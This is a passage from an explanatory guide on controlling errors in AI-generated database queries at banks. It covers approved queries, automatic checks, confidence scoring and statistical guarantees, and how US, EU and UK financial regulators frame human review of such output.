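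A second reviewer helps only if she can catch errors the first one missed. Suppose that she, like the first, rejects half of the wrong answers she reviews and 5% of the good ones. If her misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, the share of approved answers that are wrong falls from 18% to about 11%. But if both reviewers look at the same total and neither can see that the query counted joint accounts twice, she may catch none of the remaining 150 errors. The share that are wrong then rises to about 19%, because she has rejected another 33 good answers.

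## Approved queries, automatic checks and confidence scores

A bank can also reduce the number of wrong answers that reach a reviewer. It can limit the system to queries that someone has already tested, run software checks on each new query and its result, or have the system withhold answers that look doubtful.

### Queries approved in advance

An approved query is one that a competent person has tested and authorised for a stated question. For the relationship manager's total, the bank could approve the `IN` query from the start, with a blank (a parameter) in place of "North":

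```sql
WHERE region = :region
```

When she asks about the North, the language model picks this query from a list and supplies the word "North". It doesn't write any SQL, so it cannot add the join that counts account A twice.

*FinAI Data Assistant* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind for share prices and company accounts. Two of the four authors work at the asset manager Mirae Asset. The system uses function calling, a feature of OpenAI's models. Developers give the model a description of each function and a list of the parameters it needs. In this system, each function runs one approved query. The model reads the question, then returns the name of a function and a value for each parameter. Ordinary code validates the values, puts them into the query and runs it.

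The team compared this with text-to-SQL on requests such as the latest ten daily closing prices for Nvidia. FinAI Data Assistant completed every test case, while text-to-SQL failed on some. It was also faster and much cheaper, because the model writes far less. But the test used everyday requests that the library covered, so it didn't measure how the system handles a question that no approved query fits.

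A model can also supply a wrong parameter. To find Nvidia's share price, it needs the company's ticker, the short code that identifies a share on an exchange. A wrong ticker would return a correct price for another company. OpenAI's models were almost perfectly accurate in giving tickers for companies in the NASDAQ-100 index and slightly less accurate for those in the broader S&P 500.

An approved query can also go out of date when the bank changes its definition, as the saved query for January sales did.

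### Semantic layers

Each approved query answers one kind of question, and a bank's staff may ask thousands of kinds. A semantic layer covers more of them. It is a maintained catalogue that ties business terms to approved definitions, tables and joins. Two entries might look like this:

| Term | Approved definition | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Regional balance | Each account counts once, in full, in every region where it has a holder | `accounts.balance`, with `holders` reduced to one row per account |
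| Regional deposits | As above, but only for current and savings accounts | As above, with `status` 1 or 2 |

A model can then build a new query from these parts without having to guess what a status of 2 means or which join is safe. The catalogue also shows that a question is ambiguous when a word in it, such as "balance", matches two entries.

Microsoft's *Prepare a semantic model for AI* advises firms to hide internal identifiers and other technical fields from Copilot, the company's AI assistant, so that it has fewer columns to choose from.

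A semantic layer takes work to maintain, and one wrong entry can affect every answer that uses it. It also gives the model more freedom than an approved query does, so the bank still has to check what the model builds.

### Declining when no approved method fits

A system with a fixed library needs a way to recognise questions that the library doesn't cover. Ko, Yeh and Lin (2026) study this in *VerifiQuant*, using financial formulas instead of SQL. Their system answers questions about loans, bonds and similar products from figures given in the question. It stores a "contract" for each formula, which sets out when the formula applies, what inputs it needs, what limits those inputs must meet and which conventions the user may have to settle. The contract also contains the code for the calculation.

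VerifiQuant handles a question about a loan in five steps:

1. A search finds up to four contracts that might fit. The model picks one, asks the user to be more specific, or declines because none fits.
2. The model copies the figures from the question into the contract's inputs, and code checks that nothing is missing.
3. Code checks the figures against the contract's limits. The interest rate must be below 1, so the system stops if someone enters 6 for 6%.
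4. The model checks whether the question leaves a convention open. A rate of 0.5 could mean 50% or half a percent, so the system asks.
5. The contract's code calculates the answer.

To test it, the researchers had GPT-5.2 draft 80 questions. Five people with financial training then decided, without seeing any system's output, how a system should respond to each one. By majority vote, 34 questions called for an answer. The other 46 lacked information, needed clarification or fell outside the task. All four systems in the comparison ran on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

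| System | Gave a number to the 46 it should not have answered | Answered the 34 it should have |
|---|---|---|
| VerifiQuant | 4 | 7 |
| Model with contracts and written instructions to check | 6 | 22 |
| Model alone | 10 | 34 |
| Model with contracts but no checks | 26 | 34 |

VerifiQuant gave the fewest unwarranted numbers, 4 versus 6, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.73). It answered only 11 of the 80 questions. It declined 28 of the 46 because it found no suitable contract in its small library. It identified the missing input in only 5 of the 20 questions that lacked information.

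The library also explains most of the 27 answerable questions that VerifiQuant left unanswered. It had no suitable contract for 17 of them. One question was about LIFO, a method of valuing stock, and the library had a contract only for the alternative method, FIFO. For seven more, the library had a suitable contract, but the search did not rank it in the top four. Six of those seven questions needed a simple percentage change.

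Declining more questions doesn't always prevent many errors. In another test, the researchers removed the relevant contracts for 199 questions. VerifiQuant declined 177 of them and answered 14 correctly and 8 wrongly. The version without checks wrote its own programs and answered 189 correctly and 9 wrongly, so VerifiQuant made one fewer error but gave 175 fewer correct answers.

The checks did much better when a suitable contract existed. The researchers altered questions so that none should receive a plain number, for example by removing an input or inserting an impossible value. VerifiQuant still gave a number for 10.4% of these questions, compared with 27.5% for the model with written instructions and 48.8% for the version without checks. In one case, they changed a share's earlier price to $2.50, which implied a weekly gain of 6,500%. The other two systems reported that gain, but VerifiQuant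 stopped because its contract flags any price change above 200%.

A bank should not assume that these contracts meet its own definition of "approved." A language model wrote all 250, and the software tests they passed don't establish that each formula is right.

### What a "Trusted" label means

Genie, the Databricks product that National Australia Bank uses, puts a "Trusted" label on some answers. Databricks reserves the term "trusted assets" for functions and parameterized example queries whose exact logic an author has verified. According to Databricks, the label shows users that an answer comes from a vetted query, and they can see the SQL and the parameter values. Genie itself determines whether the question matches the query's purpose.

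The label therefore means that someone checked the query earlier, not that anyone has checked today's match, parameter values or data. If the relationship manager asks for deposits and Genie selects a vetted query for all balances, she could see an answer marked as trusted that doesn't answer her question. Databricks also warns that a value of the wrong type can lead to inaccurate results, and parameters are text by default. As text, "9" sorts after "10", so a filter on days overdue could keep the wrong accounts.

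Microsoft's Power BI, a reporting product, has a similar feature called "verified answers". An author links a question to a chart, which Microsoft describes as "vetted by a human". According to Microsoft, Copilot shows the chart when a user's wording matches or resembles a stored phrase. A question about the number of customers in the North may resemble one about the number of accounts, but the answers differ.

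Genie can write a new query for questions outside the library, using ordinary examples as a guide. No one has vetted that query, and the employee has to notice that the answer lacks the label. The bank could require an approved query for a board paper and send questions without one to an analyst. It might accept a generated query with a clear warning when a banker is preparing for a client visit.

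### Checks on the query and its result

When the model does write a new query, software can check it before the employee sees a figure. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, built a system called QueryProof that does this with a semantic layer and a small language model. The model helps to interpret terms and writes the SQL, but fixed rules decide whether the system answers. The checks run in this order:

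1. **Refuse.** If the question asks for a prohibited action, such as changing data, the system refuses before the model sees it.
2. **Decline.** The system stops if the data doesn't cover the requested period, if a filter names a value that doesn't exist, or if no table or definition covers the subject.
3. **Ask.** If a term matches two definitions and the question doesn't settle which one applies, the system asks the user. "Revenue" might match two measures and "gross revenue" only one.
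4. **Check the query.** The query may only read data. It must use existing tables and columns, avoid retired columns and contain no join that the semantic layer forbids.
5. **Run it safely.** The database connection is read-only and has limits on time and rows.
6. **Check the result.** Software confirms that the query applied the filters and period the definition requires, and that the result is neither empty nor impossible.

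The faulty North query could pass all of these. It uses real columns and the right region, and 300,000 is a plausible balance. The system would catch the error only if the semantic layer forbade that join when summing balances. The bank could add the grain rule as a check, which flags any join that repeats accounts.

Lee measured how often the checks on the query and its result rejected correct queries and how often they passed wrong answers. The checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, though by the calculation used earlier for small tests, the true rate of false rejections could still be about 2%. Of 86 answers that passed during development, 14 were wrong (16%), and on a separate set 8 of 24 were wrong (33%). An employee who took "passed all checks" to mean "correct" would therefore be wrong quite often.

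### What QueryProof gained

The final test had 80 questions, half of which called for a clarification, a refusal or no answer. Lee compared QueryProof with a model more than four times as large that received only a direct prompt. He calls an answer a "false success" if the system presents it as normal but it is wrong or should not have been given.

| | Larger model | QueryProof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers returned | 65 | 37 |
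| False successes | 49 | 13 |
| False successes as a share of answers | 0.754 | 0.351 |

All 13 of QueryProof's false successes were answers to questions it should have declined or asked the user to clarify. It answered 24 of the 40 answerable questions, all correctly, and unnecessarily declined or asked for clarification on the other 16.

QueryProof and the larger model each got half of the test's 32 ordinary questions right. QueryProof gained its lead on other kinds of question. For example, it correctly declined 7 of the 16 unanswerable questions and handled all eight about renamed or retired columns. The larger model handled none of either kind.

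QueryProof had a considerable advantage in the comparison because the larger model didn't have the semantic layer. But access to the semantic layer was probably not enough on its own. When Lee let the same small model look up definitions there without the rules, its false-success rate was 0.806. He did not test the rules one by one, so it is unclear which helped most.

Several limitations make the size of the improvement uncertain. Lee designed the databases, questions, rules and scoring alone, and all the data was invented. He also found that five phrases in QueryProof's list of synonyms matched all 16 ambiguous test questions but nothing in the development questions, so they must have come from the test set. He removed them before the final run, but acknowledges that seeing the test questions may have influenced other design choices.

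The 80 questions came from only ten templates. QueryProof's rate of correct responses was 24 percentage points higher than the larger model's. Treating the questions as independent gives a 95% interval of 11 to 38 points, but accounting for the shared templates widens it to −13 to 56 points. Lee concludes that the evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

### Coverage and the error rate

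Some wrong answers will pass every rule, so a system can also estimate its confidence in each answer and withhold those below a threshold. Two figures describe the result:

Coverage = questions answered / questions asked

Error rate among answered questions = wrong answers given / questions answered

Suppose that staff ask 100 questions and the system would get 30 wrong if it answered them all. A higher threshold might have these effects:

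| Minimum confidence | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate among answered | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 100% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 14 | 70% | 20% | 14 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 5 | 50% | 10% | 25 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.8, the error rate falls to 10%, but the system withholds 25 correct answers along with 25 wrong ones. With a better confidence score, it would withhold fewer correct answers.

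Even a perfect score has a minimum cost. Liu and colleagues cite a result that applies when a system would get a share μ of all questions wrong and the firm will accept an error rate of α. The system must then decline at least this share of questions:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

Suppose a system would get 30% of questions wrong (μ) and the target error rate among the questions it answers is 10% (α). Even with a perfect confidence score, so that it declined only questions it would get wrong, it would have to decline about 22% of requests.

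### Three ways to estimate confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to prompt the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another is to run the same question through the model several times and measure how often the results agree. If four of five queries return 200,000, that answer scores 0.8.

A third method uses the probability that a language model assigns to each token, or small piece of text, as it writes. A low probability for a column name may mean that another column was almost as likely. This method requires access to those probabilities, which not every provider offers.

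Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, compared the three methods on BIRD and Spider. The ranking score below is the chance that a correct answer gets more confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The calibration gap is the average difference between confidence and actual accuracy. The results are for GPT-4o-mini:

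| Method | BIRD: ranking | BIRD: gap | Spider: ranking | Spider: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model states its confidence | 0.58 | 52 points | 0.56 | 25 points |
| Agreement among samples | 0.76 | 21 points | 0.72 | 17 points |
| Token probabilities | 0.83 | 10 points | 0.80 | 14 points |

The token method counts only the parts of a query that affect the result, such as column names and conditions, and ignores formatting. Its lead depends partly on how the researchers combined the probabilities. The table shows the better option for each test set, the average for BIRD and the product for Spider. With the average, the Spider ranking drops to 0.69, below the result for agreement among samples. The product penalises long queries. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have an average of 0.95 but a product of 0.36.

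Stated confidence also did poorly when models read tables directly instead of writing SQL. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (Voss, 2026) tested five models on 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 99.5%, but it was right 76% of the time, and its ranking score was 0.52. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, with a ranking score of 0.81.

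Voss also gave models the same table in four file formats and compared their answers. When all four answers agreed, accuracy was above 85%, and when fewer than three agreed, it was below 40%. For a call-centre system that reads rows, this comparison is an inexpensive way to find doubtful answers. The models in both studies are now old, so a newer model may judge its own answers better, but a bank should test that before relying on it.

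Sampling more queries cannot reveal a mistake that they all share. If all five queries use the faulty join, the wrong total of 300,000 gets a score of 1.

### Testing a confidence score designed by experts

Companies may combine several signals into one score. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) of the AI company Numberz.ai audited such a score from a working product. The score determines whether the system shows an answer, shows it with a warning or withholds it. It combines checks on tables, joins and numbers with a model's review of the written answer and agreement among five samples. Its designers chose the weights by judgement.

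GPT-5.1 answered 73% of the questions on BIRD correctly. Filtering by the confidence score withheld 44% of the wrong answers but also 36% of the correct ones. The extra checks made the confidence score worse, with a ranking score of 0.624 compared with 0.721 for agreement alone.

Much of the problem came from a rule that sharply reduced the score if the written answer contained any unsupported claim. The product's instructions called for commentary, so the model made remarks such as "Super Strength appears frequently in the dataset" from a single count. Such remarks are a fault, but 76% of the answers that contained one still had the right result.

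Venkat and Anjali then wrote a simpler rule and finalized it before generating any answers on Spider. The system shows an answer without a warning if at least four of the five samples agree and no check finds a problem. It adds a warning if three agree, and withholds the answer if fewer than three do. It can also withhold an answer on which all five agree if a check finds a problem such as a missing table.

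| Result on Spider | Original score | New rule | Agreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 0.566 | 0.725 | 0.749 |
| Correct answers withheld | 49.0% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| Wrong answers withheld | 54.8% | 35.6% | 35.6% |
| Accuracy of answers shown without a warning | 93.9% | 95.7% | 95.5% |

The new rule withheld far fewer correct answers, but also fewer wrong ones. It helped readers of unflagged answers only modestly, because 92.6% of all the answers were correct anyway. About 31 of the 73 wrong answers still appeared without a warning.

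The audit also shows why a vendor's demonstration can mislead a buyer. The researchers planted errors in correct answers, 60 of each kind. The original score withheld every answer with an invented table, a bad join, a placeholder shown as a real value or a wrong number in the text. It withheld 70–90% of answers with errors that required a model to judge the meaning, such as a wrong aggregate. But it withheld only 44% of the wrong answers the model produced by itself on BIRD. Many real errors, unlike planted ones, don't fit a check that someone has already thought of.

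Using a second model may help, since it may not share the first one's misreading. Adding one answer per question from Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the ranking on Spider. But neither model can supply a definition that the bank has never written down. Venkat and Anjali illustrate this with a question about how many sites in one state hold a chemical. The true figure is 213, but the location column gives 2 because staff stopped filling it in years ago and now record the state in the site's code, so every sample could agree on the wrong answer.

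These results depend on which answers another model graded as correct. When the researchers changed that model's instructions and regraded the same BIRD answers, measured accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. Two people checked ten Spider answers and agreed with all of the model's grades, but ten answers are too few to show that the grading is reliable. The new rule still ranked answers better than the original score under both sets of grades and under a strict comparison with the reference results.

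### Guarantees that depend on the answer key

Some systems offer a statistical guarantee along with the score. The method is called conformal risk control. The firm takes n past questions, marks the system's answers as right or wrong, and chooses the lowest confidence threshold that satisfies this condition:

(w + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here w is the number of wrong answers the system would give at that threshold, and α is the limit the firm has chosen. With 99 past questions and a limit of 10%, w can be at most 9. If future questions resemble the past ones, the chance that the system answers a question wrongly is at most 10% on average.

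A buyer can easily misread that promise, because the 10% limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, it meets the limit, yet one in five of the answers people receive is wrong. The bank would need a different guarantee to limit the error rate among answered questions.

The guarantee also depends on who decides what counts as wrong. Liu and colleagues tested such a guarantee on 508 questions from a harder version of Spider. For each question, a model wrote 50 queries, and the score was the share that returned the most common result. They set the threshold on half the questions, with an error limit of 10%, and measured errors on the other half.

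The system's error rate stayed at about 10% when answers were marked in the usual way, by comparing their results with those of a reference query on one database. When two SQL experts judged the answers of two models, the error rates were 20.0% and 17.2%. The calculation was sound, but the comparison had accepted queries that the experts considered wrong.

Using several databases to mark the answers also failed to reproduce the experts' error rate, giving a figure that was too low for one model and too high for the other. A bank would do better to have people mark a sample of its own questions against the approved definitions. If their reference query counts joint accounts twice, 300,000 will be accepted as correct under the guarantee.

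The bank also has to set the threshold again when its questions change. If the past questions were all about current balances, the guarantee doesn't apply once staff start asking for month-end figures. Liu and colleagues similarly treat their results on new databases as a stress test rather than a guarantee.

### Errors that get through

How well these controls work depends on the kind of error. The table applies them to faults from the relationship manager's question:

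| Fault | Approved query | Automatic checks | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A join counts joint accounts twice | Prevents it if the tester included joint accounts | Catch it if a rule covers the join | Misses it if every sample uses the join |
| The query uses the wrong status code | Prevents it if the approved code is right | Catch it if the definition specifies the code | Misses it if every sample uses the code |
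| She wanted deposits, not all balances | The model may pick the wrong query | Can prompt a question if the term has two definitions | May show it if the samples differ |
| The bank has changed its definition | Misses it until someone updates the query | Miss it until someone updates the catalogue | Misses it if the model has only the old definition |
| An overnight load entered account B twice | Misses it | Miss it unless they test for duplicates | Misses it |

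Combining the controls helps most when they rely on different information. If the approved query, the checks and the answer key all come from the same wrong definition, the query will return a wrong total that passes the checks and matches the answer key. With the duplicate load, the query is correct and every sample returns the same 250,000, so the bank needs a control total from outside the system to catch the error.

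## What financial regulators ask of human oversight

A bank is responsible for its figures whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a language model produced them. That responsibility comes from laws and binding rules, most of them older than generative AI. Regulators have also published guidance on AI, which describes good practice and what supervisors may ask about. A bank that checks a generated total less thoroughly than the guidance suggests may not have broken any rule, but it may well have broken a law if the total is wrong and causes it to misinform a customer or file a false return.

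### The US model guidance of April 2026

In 2011, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, the harm a bank can suffer by relying on a wrong or misused model. On 17 April 2026, it replaced that guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates.

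That definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it. The agencies also excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can act on their own) because both are new and changing quickly.

The guidance is not enforceable. The OCC states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it, and expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

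### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC addressed generative AI in Bulletin 2026-54 on 4 November 2026. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduces a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI in general, including simple chat tools.) The framework applies to national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks, according to the law firm Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). It does not cover brokers, insurers or credit unions.

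The OCC's AI framework creates no new requirements. The OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), but examiners may refer to it. Before the framework appeared, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were already using routine examinations to ask banks detailed questions about AI governance, outside suppliers and emergency shut-offs, according to Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026).

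Examiners can sort each use of AI into one of four tiers. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets them out with the OCC's examples:

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, with little or no way to reverse the action; large financial or customer impact; partly or fully autonomous | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds |
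| 2: High | Acts directly or carries great weight in a decision; a person monitors it; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting, messages an agent sends to customers, handling of money-laundering alerts |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision that a person must review; limited data sensitivity; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos, assisted research |
| 4: Low | No exposure of customer or financial data; no direct action; fully under human control | Internal productivity tools, general questions from employees |

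The tiers are illustrative. The framework has no mandatory scoring formula or fixed set of controls for each tier, as Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) points out. Examiners should consider what could go wrong and how freely the system can act, so a simple program that can start payments may worry them more than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

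An internal tool does not automatically get a low rating. Coding help, for example, is generally in Tier 4, but it is in Tier 2 if the code changes the bank's internal software or its access to data. A text-to-SQL system also writes code, and it seems closer to Tier 4 if it can only read data. But if a bank saves a generated query and builds a regular report on it, that code is in lasting use. Crowell & Moring cites a May 2026 advisory from New York's financial regulator that mentions additional testing and human oversight of AI-written code before a firm puts it into production.

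Two other points in the framework are closely relevant to the errors in account totals. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* reports that the OCC recognises that an AI system can run normally in a technical sense while doing something harmful. The OCC also warns that a system may behave differently on similar prompts, so a single round of validation may not be enough. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that monitoring may need to cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. A high overall score would not satisfy an examiner who asked about month-end balances or joint accounts.

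### What a reviewer must have

The framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. With a human on the loop, the system works by itself while a person watches and can intervene.

In both cases, the OCC wants the person's role to be substantive rather than "a nominal click", a phrase Crowell & Moring quotes from the OCC. According to the National Law Review's summary of the framework, a reviewer needs the expertise and information to evaluate what the system has done, and the authority and capacity to reject, change or stop it.

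Measured against that list, many reviewers in a bank would fall short on at least one point:

- A relationship manager who can't read SQL lacks the expertise, even if the chat window shows her the query.
- A junior analyst may understand the query perfectly but have no authority to hold back a figure that the head of the region wants in tonight's board paper.
- A team leader with both skill and authority may have no time. If she spends one minute on each row of a refund list with 6,000 customers, she needs 100 hours.

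The OCC anticipated that reviewers might have too little time. Greenberg Traurig notes that a high volume of approvals, or monitoring that leaves too little time to step in, may undermine oversight. A bank may also have to show that its reviewers check the answers they approve. Crowell & Moring suggests that records of approvals and interventions can help. However, a record of 2,000 approvals and no rejections could mean either that the system is excellent or that the reviewer didn't check its answers.

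All these qualities together make a good review possible, but they do not show how many errors a reviewer catches. In the experiments described earlier, people who could read SQL still accepted wrong results that looked plausible. So a bank that rates a tool as lower risk because a person reviews its answers is relying on a catch rate it may never have measured.

### An assistant that only reports account totals

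Consider an internal assistant that answers questions like the relationship manager's. It can read account records but cannot change them, send messages or make payments.

Under the April guidance, probably neither part of the assistant is a model. The language model that writes the query is generative AI, which the agencies explicitly excluded. That exclusion applies even if one considers a language model a statistical method whose output here is a number. The query that adds up the balances is simple arithmetic. Its total is not an estimate like a forecast loss, because the balances are in the ledger and a correct query adds them exactly.

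If the bank feeds the total into a conventional credit-risk model, the guidance still covers that model, and a double-counted balance would be a fault in its input. A confidence threshold set by statistical methods might itself count as a model, since it applies statistical theory to estimate how often answers are wrong. But the bank could also treat the threshold as part of the excluded AI system, and the OCC's definition doesn't settle which reading is correct.

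The November framework covers the assistant. Tier 4 includes general questions from employees, but it assumes that the tool exposes no customer or financial data, and the assistant reads every account in the North. Tier 3 fits better if someone must review the answer before the bank uses it, since compulsory review is one of that tier's main features. Without that review, an examiner might move the assistant up, or might leave it in Tier 3 because nobody will rely on the total for anything important.

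A bank could try to keep the assistant in a low tier by having it return only regional totals, not the names and balances on individual accounts. This protects privacy, but it also removes the rows in which a careful reader might have noticed that account A appears twice.

### When the output selects customers for a refund

Now suppose the bank has overcharged some customers, and an employee asks the same assistant which accounts are due a refund. The software, the data and the permissions have not changed. Steptoe lists seven factors that examiners may use to choose a tier, and several of them look quite different:

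| Factor | Regional total | Refund list |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of the decision | Depends on who uses the figure | Determines who receives money |
| Reversibility | The bank can issue a corrected figure | The bank can pay an omitted customer later, if it finds the omission |
| Customer or financial impact | Mostly indirect | Direct for each customer |
| Autonomy | Answers and stops | The same, unless the system also makes the payments |
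| Data sensitivity | Reads accounts, shows one figure | Shows individual accounts |
| Explainability | A checker can trace the total to a query | A checker also needs a reason for each inclusion and omission |
| Provenance (who built the system) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The refund list most likely belongs in Tier 2, because it heavily influences a decision about customers. A bank that requires an employee to approve the payment file may have a limited case for Tier 3, because the employee can check only the accounts on the list, and the query may have left out account B. If the assistant sends the refunds without approval, it starts to resemble the autonomous payment agent in Tier 1.

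The change of use does not make the query a model under the April guidance, because selecting accounts that paid a certain fee and adding up what they paid is still arithmetic. The query could become a model if the bank had to estimate each customer's loss statistically, for example because the fee had led customers to trade less.

The OCC may also treat activity outside a system's approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result appears reasonable, according to the framework as quoted by Crowell & Moring. If the bank approved the assistant only for reporting totals, the OCC could still criticize a correct refund list because nobody had tested the tool for that task. Morrison Foerster suggests that a bank write down beforehand what the system is and is not for, who may use it, which data it may reach, and when a person must review its output.

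Under the framework, when AI errors harm customers, the bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent confirm that the repair is complete, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The same steps make sense for any refund. In the earlier refund example, a separately built list of everyone who had paid the fee would have exposed the missing payment to B.

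The legal position changes more than the tier does. Consumer law applies to the refund whatever tool the bank used, and a misleading letter about a fee may violate it. Since 2 November 2026, OCC and FDIC examiners have had only limited grounds for issuing a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank must address. According to Crowell & Moring, they need an actual violation of banking or related law, or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk. Neither a departure from the AI framework nor the possibility of a future legal violation is enough on its own. A refund that unlawfully omitted customers could therefore justify such a finding, but careless review of an internal total rarely would.

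### Brokers and FINRA's supervision rule

FINRA's binding Rule 3110 requires each broker to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. The firm must have written procedures, and it keeps final responsibility for supervision. Under those procedures, a registered principal, who is a qualified supervisor, must review the firm's securities transactions and record that review in writing.

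Rule 3110 doesn't specifically address totals from a chat tool, so the firm has to decide what reasonable supervision of them involves, based on how they are used. If a compliance officer asks for all accounts with unusually heavy trading, a faulty join that drops some of them weakens the supervision that the rule requires. A wrong client count in an internal sales presentation may have no such effect.

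FINRA's statements on generative AI are guidance. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, from June 2024, FINRA created no new requirements but reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. A firm that uses generative AI for supervision should have policies on data integrity and on the model's reliability and accuracy. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA also suggests human review of outputs and regular checks for errors and bias, but leaves the number and depth of those checks to the firm.

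### The Basel principles on risk data

The most detailed expectations about totals are in *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (known to bankers as BCBS 239), which the Basel Committee published in 2013, a decade before chat systems. The Committee, in which central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, addressed the principles to the world's most systemically important banks and encourages national supervisors to apply them to other large ones. It cannot make law, so the principles bind a bank only as far as its own supervisor enforces them.

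Several of the principles bear directly on the relationship manager's 200,000, if the bank uses such totals to measure risk:

- **Accuracy.** Controls over risk data should be as strong as those over accounting data.
- **Reconciliation.** The bank should compare risk data with its sources, including accounting records where appropriate, and should reconcile and validate its risk reports.
- **Definitions.** The bank should keep a dictionary of the concepts it uses, so that "balance" means the same thing in every department.
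- **Manual work.** The bank should produce risk data largely by automatic means to reduce errors. Where staff rely on spreadsheets or similar tools, it should have effective controls over them, and it should document and justify any manual workaround.

A generated query doesn't fit neatly into the last of these. The process looks automatic because nobody adds up the balances by hand, but the model may write a new, untested query for each question, which makes the result more like a spreadsheet that an employee built this morning. An approved query is much closer to what the Committee had in mind.

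In the principles, the Committee also accepts that people may need to intervene in tasks that call for professional judgement, but it prefers more automation for many others. On that view, a person should decide whether the board wants deposits or all balances, and tested software should join the data and add up the amounts.

Under US banking law, an officer of a national bank must declare that its quarterly report of condition is true and correct to the best of their knowledge, and directors must attest to the report. The officer makes the same declaration whether the report contains an AI-generated total or was compiled by hand.

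### The European Union's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act is binding and classifies AI systems by their intended use. Two of its high-risk uses are specific to finance: assessing individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The credit category has an exception for detecting financial fraud.

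An assistant that reports regional balances falls under neither list entry. The refund list probably doesn't either, because the bank is returning money and not judging anyone's credit. So the same task could be in the second-highest of the four tiers in the OCC's non-binding framework and still not be subject to the high-risk duties of the Act, which is binding. Those duties may apply if a lender uses the assistant to total an applicant's debts as part of a credit assessment. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile individuals.

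For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. ignore, override or reverse it;
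5. intervene or stop the system.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, which designs the system. Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement is similar to the OCC's description of a reviewer, but it is legally binding. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify individuals from biometric data, not for any financial use on the list.

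These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list. Other EU law already covers a query tool, whatever its risk class. The General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, requires firms to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. It also requires them to keep that data secure, which a bank could fail to do if a join by district sent one client's details to another.

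### The United Kingdom's wider definition of a model

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its financial regulators apply their existing rules and expectations to AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, set out its expectations on model risk in a 2023 statement, SS1/23. The statement applies to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements.

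SS1/23 defines a model more broadly than the April guidance in the United States. It includes methods that rest on mathematical theories, does not require the output to be an estimate, and does not exclude generative AI. The regulator also wants banks to consider similar controls for calculations based on fixed rules that are not models, if they are complex and materially affect decisions. A simple regional sum would probably still fall outside, but a long query that selects customers for refunds might qualify. A bank that operates in both countries could therefore have good reason to put the same assistant through model-risk controls in London but not in New York.

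The statement is only an expectation, but the UK's rules on senior managers are binding. When a firm breaks a requirement, regulators can act personally against the senior manager responsible for that area if she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A manager who let staff act on AI-generated refund lists without any check would have some difficulty showing that she took such steps.

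The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has considered the quality of human review more generally. It wrote in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough for meaningful involvement. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, explains that the committee was discussing automated decisions and wanted reviewers to have enough information and independence to reach their own view. Crick, a UK government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's report does not bind banks, but its account of review closely resembles those of the OCC and the AI Act.

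### Flexible guidance and the uncertainty it leaves

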